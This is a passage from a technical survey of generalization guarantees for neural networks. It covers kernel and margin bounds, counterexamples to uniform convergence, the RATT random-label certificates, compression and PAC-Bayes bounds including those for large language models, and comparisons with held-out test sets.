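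Over random labels, $y^\top H^{-1}y$ averages at least $2n$. Its average is the sum of $1/\lambda_i$, where the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of $H$. The diagonal entries of $H$ are all $\tfrac12$, so the eigenvalues add up to $n/2$, and the smallest possible sum of $1/\lambda_i$ is $2n$, reached when they are all equal. This makes the bound at least about 2, or 200%. To beat guessing on true labels, $y^\top H^{-1}y$ would have to be below $n/8$, at least 16 times smaller than its average over random labels.

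Arora and colleagues found that the measure differed clearly between true and random labels, and that it rose with test error as they randomised more of the labels. They do not state that the full guarantee was below 1 on the true labels, but they proved that the measure becomes small with enough data when the labels follow some simple rules. For instance, if $y=\beta\cdot x$, the measure is at most $3\sqrt2\,\|\beta\|/\sqrt n$, which is 0.19 for $\|\beta\|=10$ and 50,000 examples.

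The required width is the main obstacle to using the result. The theorem on training speed needs a width that grows at least as fast as $n^7$, where $n$ is the number of training examples. With 10,000 examples, that factor alone is $10^{28}$, so the theory describes networks too wide for anyone to train.

### A bound from the training path

The kernel of a practical network changes as it learns. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization Bound of Gradient Flow through Training Trajectory and Data-dependent Kernel*, therefore add it up over the whole of training. They study gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Let $w_t$ be the weights at time $t$ and $\ell(w,z)$ the loss on example $z$. The loss path kernel for two examples is

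$$K_T(z,z')=\int_0^T\nabla\ell(w_t,z)\cdot\nabla\ell(w_t,z')\,dt.$$

It is large when a step that reduces the loss on one example tends to reduce it on the other. The final loss on any example equals its initial loss minus the average of its kernel values with the training examples. The trained loss is thus a linear function of features, and the calculation from the start of this section applies again. The main term of the resulting bound on the gap is

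$$\Gamma=\frac{2}{\sqrt n}\sqrt{L_S(w_0)-L_S(w_T)}\;\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\int_0^T\|\nabla\ell(w_t,z_i)\|^2dt},$$

where $L_S$ is the training loss. The first square root plays the part of $B$ and the second the part of $R$.

This kernel depends on the training set, which would normally invalidate the argument. Chen and colleagues address this by proving that replacing one example changes the path only slightly, so typical training sets produce similar kernels.

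They tested the formula on 4,000 CIFAR-10 images of cats and dogs, using a two-layer network with 400 hidden units and full-batch gradient descent. On the trained network, the spectral-norm bound was 12,557. If it fell as $1/\sqrt n$ with everything else unchanged, reducing it to 0.5 would take about 2.5 trillion images. $\Gamma$ was far smaller and followed the actual gap, rising at first and then levelling off. It also grew when they randomised more of the labels, because noisier labels keep the gradients large for longer.

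But $\Gamma$ is only one part of the guarantee, and the theorem has several conditions:

- **The loss** must lie between 0 and 1. The cat-and-dog experiment used the logistic loss, which has no upper limit.
- **Smoothness.** A small change in the weights must cause a proportionally small change in both the loss and its gradient.
- **The training method** is gradient flow, which real training with finite steps only approximates.
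- **Training time.** For non-convex losses, such as those of deep networks, an extra error term is negligible for short runs. When training time grows in proportion to $n$, this term no longer shrinks with more data.

The bound also includes a confidence term, which is 0.12 for 4,000 images and $\delta=0.05$. Chen and colleagues report that a version for stochastic gradient descent follows the gap of a ResNet-18 on all of CIFAR-10. However, that version has an extra error of order $T/\sqrt n$, which exceeds 1, ignoring constants, once $T$ passes 224. In these experiments, $\Gamma$ is good evidence about the trend of the gap but does not certify the gap's size.

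### When margins stop predicting overfitting

A bound that is too large to guarantee anything about test error might still show when a network begins to overfit. Zhu, Huang and Yao (2018), in *Rethinking Breiman's Dilemma in Neural Networks*, found that whether it does depends on the network's size. They trained a five-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the labels randomly permuted, and tracked its spectrally normalised margins.

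In a network with 50 channels per layer and 92,610 parameters, test error started to rise after about 10 epochs. The largest training margins stopped growing and began to shrink at about the same time, so someone watching only the training set could have stopped training there. A network with 400 channels per layer and about 5.8 million parameters overfitted in a similar way, but all its training margins kept improving, so they didn't show when to stop.

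Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to the small network having to reduce some of its large margins to correct its remaining mistakes, while the large one can increase every margin at once, including those on wrong labels. The statistician Leo Breiman had found the same problem in 1999 with boosting, which combines many simple classifiers. He designed an algorithm that produced larger margins than the standard one across the whole training set, yet had higher test error.

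### Norms that grow with the sample

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, found a setting in which existing guarantees get looser with more data, when they should get tighter. They trained fully connected networks of depth 5 and width 1,024 on MNIST subsets of different sizes, using the true labels and a batch size of 1. They stopped each run when 99% of the training examples had a margin of at least 10, which made the runs comparable.

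| Quantity | Growth with $n$ | Effect of doubling the data |
|---|---|---|
| Distance of the weights from their initial values | at least $n^{0.4}$ | × 1.3 or more |
| Product of spectral norms | about $n$ | × 2 |
| Spectral-norm bounds on the gap | at least $n^{0.68}$ | × 1.6 or more |
| Test error | $n^{-0.43}$ | × 0.74 |

The bounds divide by $\sqrt n$, but the norms in the numerator grow faster than $\sqrt n$, so even 2.5 trillion images would not make the earlier cat-and-dog bound useful. This growth does not occur in every setting, since the bounds did better with larger batches. Still, Nagarajan and Kolter suspected that uniform convergence itself was at fault, and they constructed a problem to prove that it can be.

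### A learner that defeats uniform convergence

The task has two equally likely labels. The first coordinate of each input is $2y/\sqrt n$, which reveals the label $y$. The other $D$ coordinates are Gaussian noise with variance $32/D$ each, so the noise vector $z$ has a squared length of about 32. A linear classifier starts with zero weights and takes one gradient step per example to increase $y\,h(x)$. Its final weights are

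$$w_1=2\sqrt n,\qquad w_2=\sum_{i=1}^ny_iz_i.$$

Training has fitted the first weight to the rule and the rest to the noise. As a numerical example, let $D=1{,}024\,n$. The table gives $y\,h(x)$, which is positive when the prediction is correct.

| Input | From the first coordinate | From the noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New example | 4 | 0, give or take 1 | about 4 |
| Training example | 4 | 32, give or take 1 | about 36 |
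| Training example with its noise reversed | 4 | −32, give or take 1 | about −28 |

A new example's noise is almost perpendicular to the memorised noise, so the classifier gets only about 3 in 100,000 new examples wrong. But if we form a data set $S'$ by replacing each training input's noise $z_i$ with $-z_i$ and keeping its label, the classifier gets every example in $S'$ wrong. Gaussian noise is symmetric, so $S'$ and the original $S$ are equally likely training sets.

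Uniform convergence permits us to ignore a fraction $\delta$ of possible training sets, but it must hold on all the others. Nagarajan and Kolter make the class as small as possible by including only the functions that the learner returns on the training sets that remain. The bound still fails, for any $\delta$ up to $\tfrac14$:

1. Choose any collection of training sets with total probability at least $1-\delta$.
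2. Since $S$ and $S'$ have the same distribution, each falls outside the collection with probability at most $\delta$. Both are inside it with probability at least $1-2\delta\ge\tfrac12$.
3. For almost every $S$, the learned function $h_S$ has a tiny true error $\varepsilon$ and misclassifies all of $S'$.
4. Some $S$ therefore satisfies all of these conditions. Its function $h_S$ is in the class, and $S'$ is one of the sets on which the bound must hold. There, the error of $h_S$ is 1 while its true error is $\varepsilon$, so the bound is at least $1-\varepsilon$.

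Choosing a different fraction to ignore does not help, because each function has its own bad data set and the ignored sets must be the same for all functions.

Every function in this class has almost no true error, so none has a true error far above its training error. The failure is in the harmless direction, where a function does worse on a sample than in general. Rademacher complexity does not distinguish the two directions, because the proof of the bound works equally well with training and true error swapped. The average complexity of the class is therefore also nearly 1. The norm bound is no more useful, because the weights have length $6\sqrt n$ and so $2BR/(\gamma\sqrt n)$ is about 1.9 however large $n$ is.

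Nagarajan and Kolter found a similar effect in an ordinary ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units, which they trained to tell whether points came from a sphere of radius 1 or one of radius 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions. Test error fell roughly as $1/\sqrt n$ as the number of training examples $n$ grew from about 4,000 to 65,000. But when they moved each training point straight to the other sphere and switched its label, the network misclassified every moved point. Its decision boundary separated the spheres well overall but bent around each training point.

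Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that deep networks generally combine a simple large-scale rule with tiny fluctuations near the training data. Bounds on compressed or randomly perturbed networks may succeed because compression and perturbation remove these fluctuations. Nagarajan and Kolter's result does not cover one-sided bounds, although they know of no easy way to make the existing tools one-sided. It also leaves open whether uniform convergence works for networks trained with explicit regularisation such as weight decay.

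### Replies to the argument

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, accept the counterexample but apply uniform convergence to a different function. They compare the learned function $h$ with a surrogate $Q$, a similar function that depends less on the details of the training set. The average gap of $h$ is the sum of three parts:

- the true error of $h$ minus that of $Q$
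- the gap of $Q$
- the training error of $Q$ minus that of $h$.

Uniform convergence only has to control the second part, and other arguments can handle the rest.

Their main example resembles the reversed noise. Inputs are strings of $2d$ random bits, and the label depends on whether more than half of the bits are 1. The learned classifier is right everywhere except on the exact opposites of training inputs, in which every bit is flipped. Its true error is negligible, but it fails completely on the data set of opposites, which is as likely as the original. The surrogate forgets the first $k$ bits of each training input and redraws them at random for every prediction, so it rarely recognises an opposite. The average gap of the original classifier is then at most

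$$(n-1)2^{-2d}+2\sqrt{\ln2}\,\sqrt{n\big((2d-k)n+1\big)}\;2^{-k}.$$

For 50,000 strings of 100 bits, forgetting 20 bits gives a bound of 0.71, and forgetting 30 gives 0.0006.

Negrea and colleagues also treat linear regression with more features than examples, where the learner fits noisy labels exactly. Their surrogate is the function the same learner would have found from noiseless labels. Uniform convergence holds for these surrogates under known conditions on the inputs, although it fails for the learned functions. Uniform convergence can therefore still be part of an explanation of generalization, but this approach does not give a guarantee for a real network, because constructing the surrogate requires knowing the noise or the distribution of the data.

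Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, instead consider only functions that fit the training set perfectly and have a small norm. This excludes the troublesome pairs in the counterexample, since a function that misclassifies $S'$ does not fit $S'$. For linear regression with Gaussian data, the bounds are tight enough to show when a model that fits noise still approaches the best possible test error as the sample grows. The proof relies on the Gaussian assumption, so it does not carry over directly to deep networks.

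In *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) reach a more general negative result about bounds computed from the training set and the learned function, which include the margin bounds above. When a model has far more capacity than data, no such bound can be close to the true error for every learning algorithm and every distribution. The same training set and function could arise from a distribution on which the function predicts new cases well or from one on which it predicts them badly, and a valid bound has to allow for both. Even a bound that also uses the learning algorithm cannot be tight on every distribution if the algorithm learns some distributions well, so tight guarantees need assumptions about the data.

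One recent result makes such an assumption. Yu, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of Neural Networks Minimizing Empirical Risk Based on Expressive Ability*, suppose that some two-layer ReLU network of width $W_0$, with all parameters between −1 and 1, classifies every possible input correctly with a score of at least $c$. Any network of larger width $W$ that minimises the training loss under the same limits then has a true error of at most a constant times

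$$\frac{W_0}{cW}+\frac{d\,(W_0+c)\sqrt{\ln(4d)}}{c\sqrt n}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $d$ is the number of input coordinates. Extra width makes this bound smaller, in agreement with experiments and unlike most norm bounds. The bound is far from useful at ordinary sample sizes, though. For 50,000 images with 2,352 coordinates each, the middle term is at least 32 before the unknown constant, whatever $W_0$ and $c$ are. Yu and colleagues also prove that some dependence on $W_0$ is unavoidable. For certain distributions, a network that minimises the training loss on fewer than about $W_0$ examples generalises poorly.

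## Guarantees that can be computed for a trained network

Norm and margin bounds are usually far too large to certify a practical network. Some other bounds are small enough to be useful because they depend on the particular trained network. The main term in one of them comes from random labels.

### Random labels mixed into the training set

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2021), in *RATT* (short for "randomly assign, train and track"), use random labels to certify a single network. Their method needs a batch of unlabelled inputs from the same distribution as the training data. For two classes, it works as follows:

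1. Give each of the $m$ unlabelled inputs a label by coin toss.
2. Add these examples to the $n$ correctly labelled ones, with $m<n$, and train on all of them as usual.
3. Measure the network's error separately on the clean examples, $\widehat{\mathrm{err}}_S$, and on the randomly labelled ones, $\widehat{\mathrm{err}}_R$.

If $h$ has the lowest possible training error on the combined set, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

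$$\mathrm{err}(h)\le\widehat{\mathrm{err}}_S(h)+\big(1-2\,\widehat{\mathrm{err}}_R(h)\big)+\Big(\sqrt2\,\widehat{\mathrm{err}}_R(h)+2+\frac{m}{2n}\Big)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\delta)}{m}}.$$

Since the accuracy on the random labels is $a=1-\widehat{\mathrm{err}}_R$, the middle term equals $2a-1$. This is the correlation of $h$ itself with the random labels, whereas the Rademacher bound uses the highest correlation in the whole class. Garg and colleagues prove that the correlation of $h$ exceeds the average Rademacher complexity by at most a small sampling term. It can also be far lower, which makes the guarantee for $h$ stronger.

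This follows from the labels that the coin tosses got wrong, about half of them. With two classes, a prediction that disagrees with a wrong label is correct, so the error of $h$ measured against wrong labels on new inputs is one minus its true error. Apart from sampling error, an exact minimiser must fit the wrong labels in its training set at least as well as wrong labels on new inputs. If it disagrees with 90% of the wrong labels it trained on, it will disagree with at least about 90% of new ones, so its true error is at most about 10%.

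The bound can be computed without knowing which of the random labels are wrong, because the error on the random batch is the average of the errors on its correct and incorrect halves, and the error on the correct half is close to $\widehat{\mathrm{err}}_S$. The error on the incorrect half is therefore about $2\,\widehat{\mathrm{err}}_R-\widehat{\mathrm{err}}_S$, and subtracting this from 1 gives the first two terms of the bound.

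Suppose there are 40,000 clean examples and 8,000 random ones, and the network gets 5% of the clean labels and 47% of the random labels wrong. With $\delta=0.05$, its true error is at most

$$0.05+(1-0.94)+0.065=0.175.$$

If training continues until the network fits every label, the middle term rises to 1 and the bound becomes vacuous.

### What the theorem covers

Garg and colleagues prove this result for exact minimisers of the number of errors, with or without a regulariser whose strength does not depend on the data. Gradient descent needs a different argument because it minimises a different loss.

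They supply one for linear models trained on squared error. Such a model fits a mislabelled point at least as well when the point is in the training set as when it is left out. The proof also needs a stability condition, that removing one example changes the error on a new one by at most $\beta/n$ on average. The price is an extra term,

$$\sqrt{\frac4\delta\Big(\frac1m+\frac{3\beta}{m+n}\Big)},$$

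which is 0.12 in the example if $\beta=1$. The certificate rises from 17.5% to about 27%, even though another part of the confidence term shrinks. The result extends to kernel methods and to networks wide enough to behave like them.

For ordinary deep networks, Garg and colleagues rely on the assumption that a network's error on the wrongly labelled examples in its training set is no higher than its error on new wrongly labelled examples, apart from a sampling term. This is plausible, since training pushes the network towards the labels it receives, but some learners violate it. One version of the counterexample learner described earlier returns a table with the true label for every training point and the wrong label for everything else. On the mixed training set, it has no errors on the clean examples and 50% on the random ones. The formula would give an upper bound of 6.6% on the true error,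 which is actually 100%. The assumption would also need checking for self-adaptive training, which is designed to stop fitting the labels it was given.

### How tight the certificates are

None of the experiments by Garg and colleagues violated the bound. In one, they fine-tuned BERT, a language model, on 20,000 labelled film reviews and 4,000 randomly labelled ones. The bound certified an accuracy of 79.8% with 90% confidence, and the test accuracy was 88.0%. At this sample size the confidence term is about 8.5 points, enough to account for the whole 8.2-point difference.

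With $K$ classes, the middle term becomes $KA-1$, where $A$ is the accuracy on the random labels. This is $K-1$ times the multi-class correlation given earlier, so the bound loosens quickly as the number of classes grows. With 100 classes, an accuracy of 2% on random labels instead of the 1% expected from guessing adds 100 percentage points to the bound. The bound was vacuous on CIFAR-100.

The published results for ten classes leave out a confidence term of 30.7 points. The table shows the accuracy that the method certifies once this term is subtracted.

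| Data and network | Without the confidence term | Certified accuracy | Test accuracy | Best test accuracy without random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, MLP | 93.1% | 62.4% | 97.4% | 97.9% |
| MNIST, ResNet | 96.8% | 66.1% | 98.8% | 98.9% |
| CIFAR-10, MLP | 48.4% | 17.7% | 54.2% | 60.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 76.4% | 45.7% | 88.9% | 92.3% |

All four certificates beat the 10% expected from guessing, but the first column makes them look much tighter than they are.

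The method depends on networks learning the real pattern before they memorise wrong labels, so it works best with early stopping or weight decay. Choosing when to stop also loosens the guarantee slightly. Someone who computes the certificate after each of 100 epochs and keeps the best should replace $\delta$ with $\delta/100$. In the two-class example, this raises the confidence term from 6.5 points to 9.3.

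### Simple classifiers on self-supervised features

The decomposition into robustness, memorisation and rationality gaps also uses label noise, and it leads to a theorem for the two-stage classifiers that Bansal and colleagues study. A large network first learns features from the images alone, for example by matching altered copies of the same image. A simple classifier, usually linear, then learns to predict the labels from the frozen features.

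Label noise cannot affect the first stage, because that stage never uses labels. Anything the final model has memorised about which labels are wrong must therefore be in the simple classifier. If a fraction $\eta$ of the labels is replaced at random, Bansal and colleagues prove that

$$\text{memorisation gap}\le\frac1\eta\sqrt{\frac{C}{2n}},$$

where $C$ measures how much information the simple classifier holds about the noise, in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). The size of the feature network does not appear. (The proof treats every replaced label as wrong. With ten classes, a tenth of the replacements are correct by luck, so the limit should be about 11% larger.)

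In end-to-end training, the labels influence every weight, so the whole network counts as the classifier. A network that fits every noisy label has stored all the information in the noise, which is 0.28 nats per example with ten classes and $\eta=0.05$. The limit then exceeds 700%.

Even for a linear classifier, with 50,000 examples and $\eta=0.05$, the limit is below 100% only if $C$ is under 250 nats, about the content of eleven 32-bit weights. Bansal and colleagues therefore repeat the noisy training 20 times on CIFAR-10 and estimate how much information the classifier's mistakes contain about the noise, rather than counting weights.

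The table gives some of their results in percentage points. SimCLR, its successor SimCLRv2 and AMDIM are methods for learning features without labels.

| Features | Generalisation gap | Robustness | Memorisation | Rationality | Limit from the theorem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SimCLR, ResNet-50 | 1.97 | 0.22 | 0.78 | 0.97 | 15.75 |
| CIFAR-10, AMDIM, own encoder | 6.68 | 2.08 | 5.69 | 0 | 70.52 |
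| CIFAR-10, AMDIM, ResNet-50 | 14.73 | 1.81 | 16.63 | 0 | 100 |
| ImageNet, SimCLRv2, ResNet-101, with augmentation | 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0 | 47.90 |

The limits are much larger than the measured memorisation gaps. The experimenter knows which labels are wrong, so measuring the gap directly gives a more accurate estimate. The theorem is useful for explaining why the gap can be small even though the feature network is huge.

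The rationality gap has no proven bound, but it cannot be left out, because the features are learned from the same images used to train the classifier. Bansal and colleagues describe a feature network that gives useful features for its training images and zeros for all others. A linear classifier on these features could have a small memorisation gap and fit random labels badly, yet do no better than guessing on new images.

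With two classes, Garg and colleagues' assumption for deep networks is almost the same as assuming a rationality gap of zero. The main difference is that Bansal and colleagues measure accuracy on new inputs with a network trained without the noise.

### Bounds from a short description

Compression bounds need neither random labels nor an assumption about how the network behaves on new inputs. Before seeing the data, choose a code that writes each possible network as a string of bits, with no string forming the beginning of another. If a network's string has $L$ bits, allow its guarantee to fail with probability $\delta2^{-L}$. For any such code these probabilities add up to at most $\delta$, so applying Hoeffding's inequality to each network gives, for all of them at once,

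$$\mathrm{err}(h)\le\widehat{\mathrm{err}}_S(h)+\sqrt{\frac{L\ln2+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The penalty for $h$ in this bound depends only on the length of $h$'s own description, whereas the counting argument used earlier for Rademacher complexity gives every function a penalty based on the size of the whole class. The bound holds however $h$ was found, as *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out.

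With 50,000 examples, two classes, zero training error and $\delta=0.05$, the bound is below the 50% error of random guessing if the description is shorter than about 36,000 bits, or 4.5 kilobytes. Guaranteeing an error below 10% requires a description shorter than about 180 bytes.

A network that fits random labels can't have such a short description. It must hold at least one bit for each two-class label, so $L$ is almost always at least about $n$. The square root is then at least $\sqrt{\ln2/2}\approx0.59$, which is worse than the 0.5 error rate of guessing. True labels can follow a pattern that takes far fewer than $n$ bits to describe, so the same architecture can have a useful bound when trained on them, even though its bound on random labels is vacuous.

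**PAC-Bayes bounds** are the general form. A prior $P$ is a probability distribution over networks fixed before seeing the data, and a posterior $Q$ is a distribution chosen afterwards. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the average true error of networks drawn from $Q$ exceeds their average training error by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(2\sqrt n/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The relative entropy $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$ is the average of $\ln(Q/P)$ over networks drawn from $Q$. It is small if fitting the data did not move $Q$ far from the prior $P$. When $Q$ is concentrated on a single network with prior probability $2^{-L}$, it equals $L\ln2$, as in the compression bound. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues stress that the usual guarantee applies to the average over $Q$. An individual network drawn from $Q$ needs a separate "single-draw" guarantee.

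*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) gave the first such guarantees for networks of practical size. Bansal and colleagues report that its bound on the error of MobileNet, a small image classifier, was 96.5%, while random guessing among the 1,000 classes gives 99.9%. The paper calls its bounds "far from tight" and estimates that compressing a network to 30 KiB, about a tenth of the size it had achieved, would make them sharp. By the formula above, the gap would then be at most 26 points.

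*PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (2022) obtained tighter bounds and argued that compressibility alone explains many of the ways networks generalise. *Position* (2025), a critique of generalisation measures, objects that a bound can be made tight by allowing a large training error in the compressed network, in which case it measures the compression scheme more than the original network. It also found that the relative entropy barely changed as the training set grew, although a good measure should reflect how the amount of data affects the difficulty of learning. *Position* disputes what the bounds explain, but they remain valid for the compressed networks.

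### Language models

A language model predicts the next token, usually a word or part of one. Its loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct token. Guessing uniformly from a vocabulary of $V=50{,}000$ tokens gives a loss of $\ln V\approx11$ nats, so an upper bound on the loss is vacuous if it exceeds that value.

A language model's loss has no upper limit, because the model can give the correct token a probability close to zero. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) mixes the model's predictions with a uniform distribution, which limits the loss. It gives the first non-vacuous bounds for pretrained language models, covering models with up to nearly a billion parameters. These bounds treat whole documents as the independent examples, and there are too few documents to allow a long description of the model.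 *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and Amos, 2024) counts tokens instead, using a method for dependent data. Its bounds need much milder compression and cover models as large as LLaMA2-70B that still write good text.

Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, tightened the dependence on description length. Suppose a model has $N$ parameters stored at $b$ bits each and trained on $D$ tokens. Its description costs about $C=(N/D)\,b\ln2$ nats per training token, and its expected loss exceeds the original model's training loss by at most

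$$C\ln V+\Sigma\sqrt C+\sqrt{2C}+\text{the loss added by rounding the weights}.$$

Here $\Sigma$ measures how much the loss varies between tokens, and $\sqrt{2C}$ is the loss added by mixing in the uniform distribution. With 20 tokens per parameter and 3 bits per parameter, Finzi and colleagues estimate that the terms total about 1.8 nats. Adding this to a typical training loss of 2 nats guarantees a loss of at most 3.8 nats, well below 11.

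The bound was evaluated on the Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, with weights rounded to 4 bits. The largest model was excluded because the rounding failed. The bound improved with model size, since the losses of larger models varied less and rounding degraded their performance less.

This bound covers the loss when the contexts from the training text stay fixed and only the next token after each one is redrawn, which is narrower than the loss on new documents. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that the step from this loss to whole sequences is not fully understood, and that next-token loss may matter less than the quality of the text a model generates.

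*Requential Coding* (2026) has since improved on the 4-bit bound by using shorter descriptions built from training data that models generate themselves. Its bound also tightens as data and model size grow together.

When training starts from an existing model, the description can be much shorter because it only has to encode the change. The work on verifiable rewards encodes only the update to the pretrained weights. For an optimised prompt, the description is the prompt itself. Twenty tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 take 216 nats to encode, which allows a gap of 74 points on 200 examples. If the prior gives more probability to likely text and each token takes only 3 nats, the allowed gap falls to 40 points. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) uses more informative priors for this reason.

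Labiad, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning without Peeking*, limit the information that enters the model in the first place. Their method proposes random changes to a language model and uses the training set only to decide which of two versions is better. After $b$ such decisions, the data have supplied $b$ bits, so for a fixed random seed the method can return at most $2^b$ models. With 300 decisions on 10,000 examples, training and true error differ by at most

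$$\sqrt{\frac{300\ln2+\ln(2/0.05)}{20{,}000}}\approx0.10,$$

however many weights the method changes. The reachable class is fixed in advance and provably small. In tests with a few hundred model evaluations, the method improved models with billions of parameters on mathematics benchmarks.

### Comparison with a held-out test set

A test set of fresh labelled examples gives a simpler guarantee. Because the network did not train on them, Hoeffding's inequality applies directly. With 10,000 examples, the true error exceeds the test error by at most

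$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/0.05)}{20{,}000}}\approx0.012$$

with 95% confidence, whatever the architecture or training method.

| Guarantee | Extra data | What remains unproved |
|---|---|---|
| RATT | unlabelled inputs | for deep networks, the assumption about wrong labels |
| Three gaps | a test set for the rationality gap | any limit on the rationality gap |
| Compression | none | the error of the network before compression |
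| Held-out test | labelled examples | nothing, for a network chosen before the test |

For a single finished network, a test set is usually the best choice. In the two-class RATT example, the confidence term alone was 6.5 points. Labelling about 360 of the 8,000 extra images and using them as a test set would give the same margin without the correlation term or the assumption. RATT is useful when unlabelled inputs are available but trustworthy new labels are not, and Garg and colleagues do not propose it as a general replacement for held-out data.

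Reusing a test set makes its error estimates less reliable. Choosing the best of 1,000 networks fixed in advance raises the margin of error only from 1.2 points to 2.2. If each new network depends on earlier test results, the number of possible networks can grow much faster. Three hundred yes-or-no answers from a test set of 10,000 could raise the margin to about 10 points, by the same calculation as for Labiad and colleagues. The effect may be smaller in practice, and Garg and colleagues cite studies that found surprisingly little overfitting from test-set reuse on large benchmarks. A compression bound holds for all networks at once, so it allows any number of comparisons. It also leaves every labelled example available for training and, unlike a test score, relates the error to a property of the network.

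All of these guarantees concern average error on data from the same distribution as the training data. If a diagnostic model is always wrong for a group that makes up 1% of patients, that group adds only one percentage point to the overall error. At another hospital, the same group might make up half of the patients. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues give the example of blood oxygen, which is lower in people who live at high altitude. A model certified on records from a coastal city could misdiagnose healthy people in the mountains, and detecting these errors would require labelled records from there.
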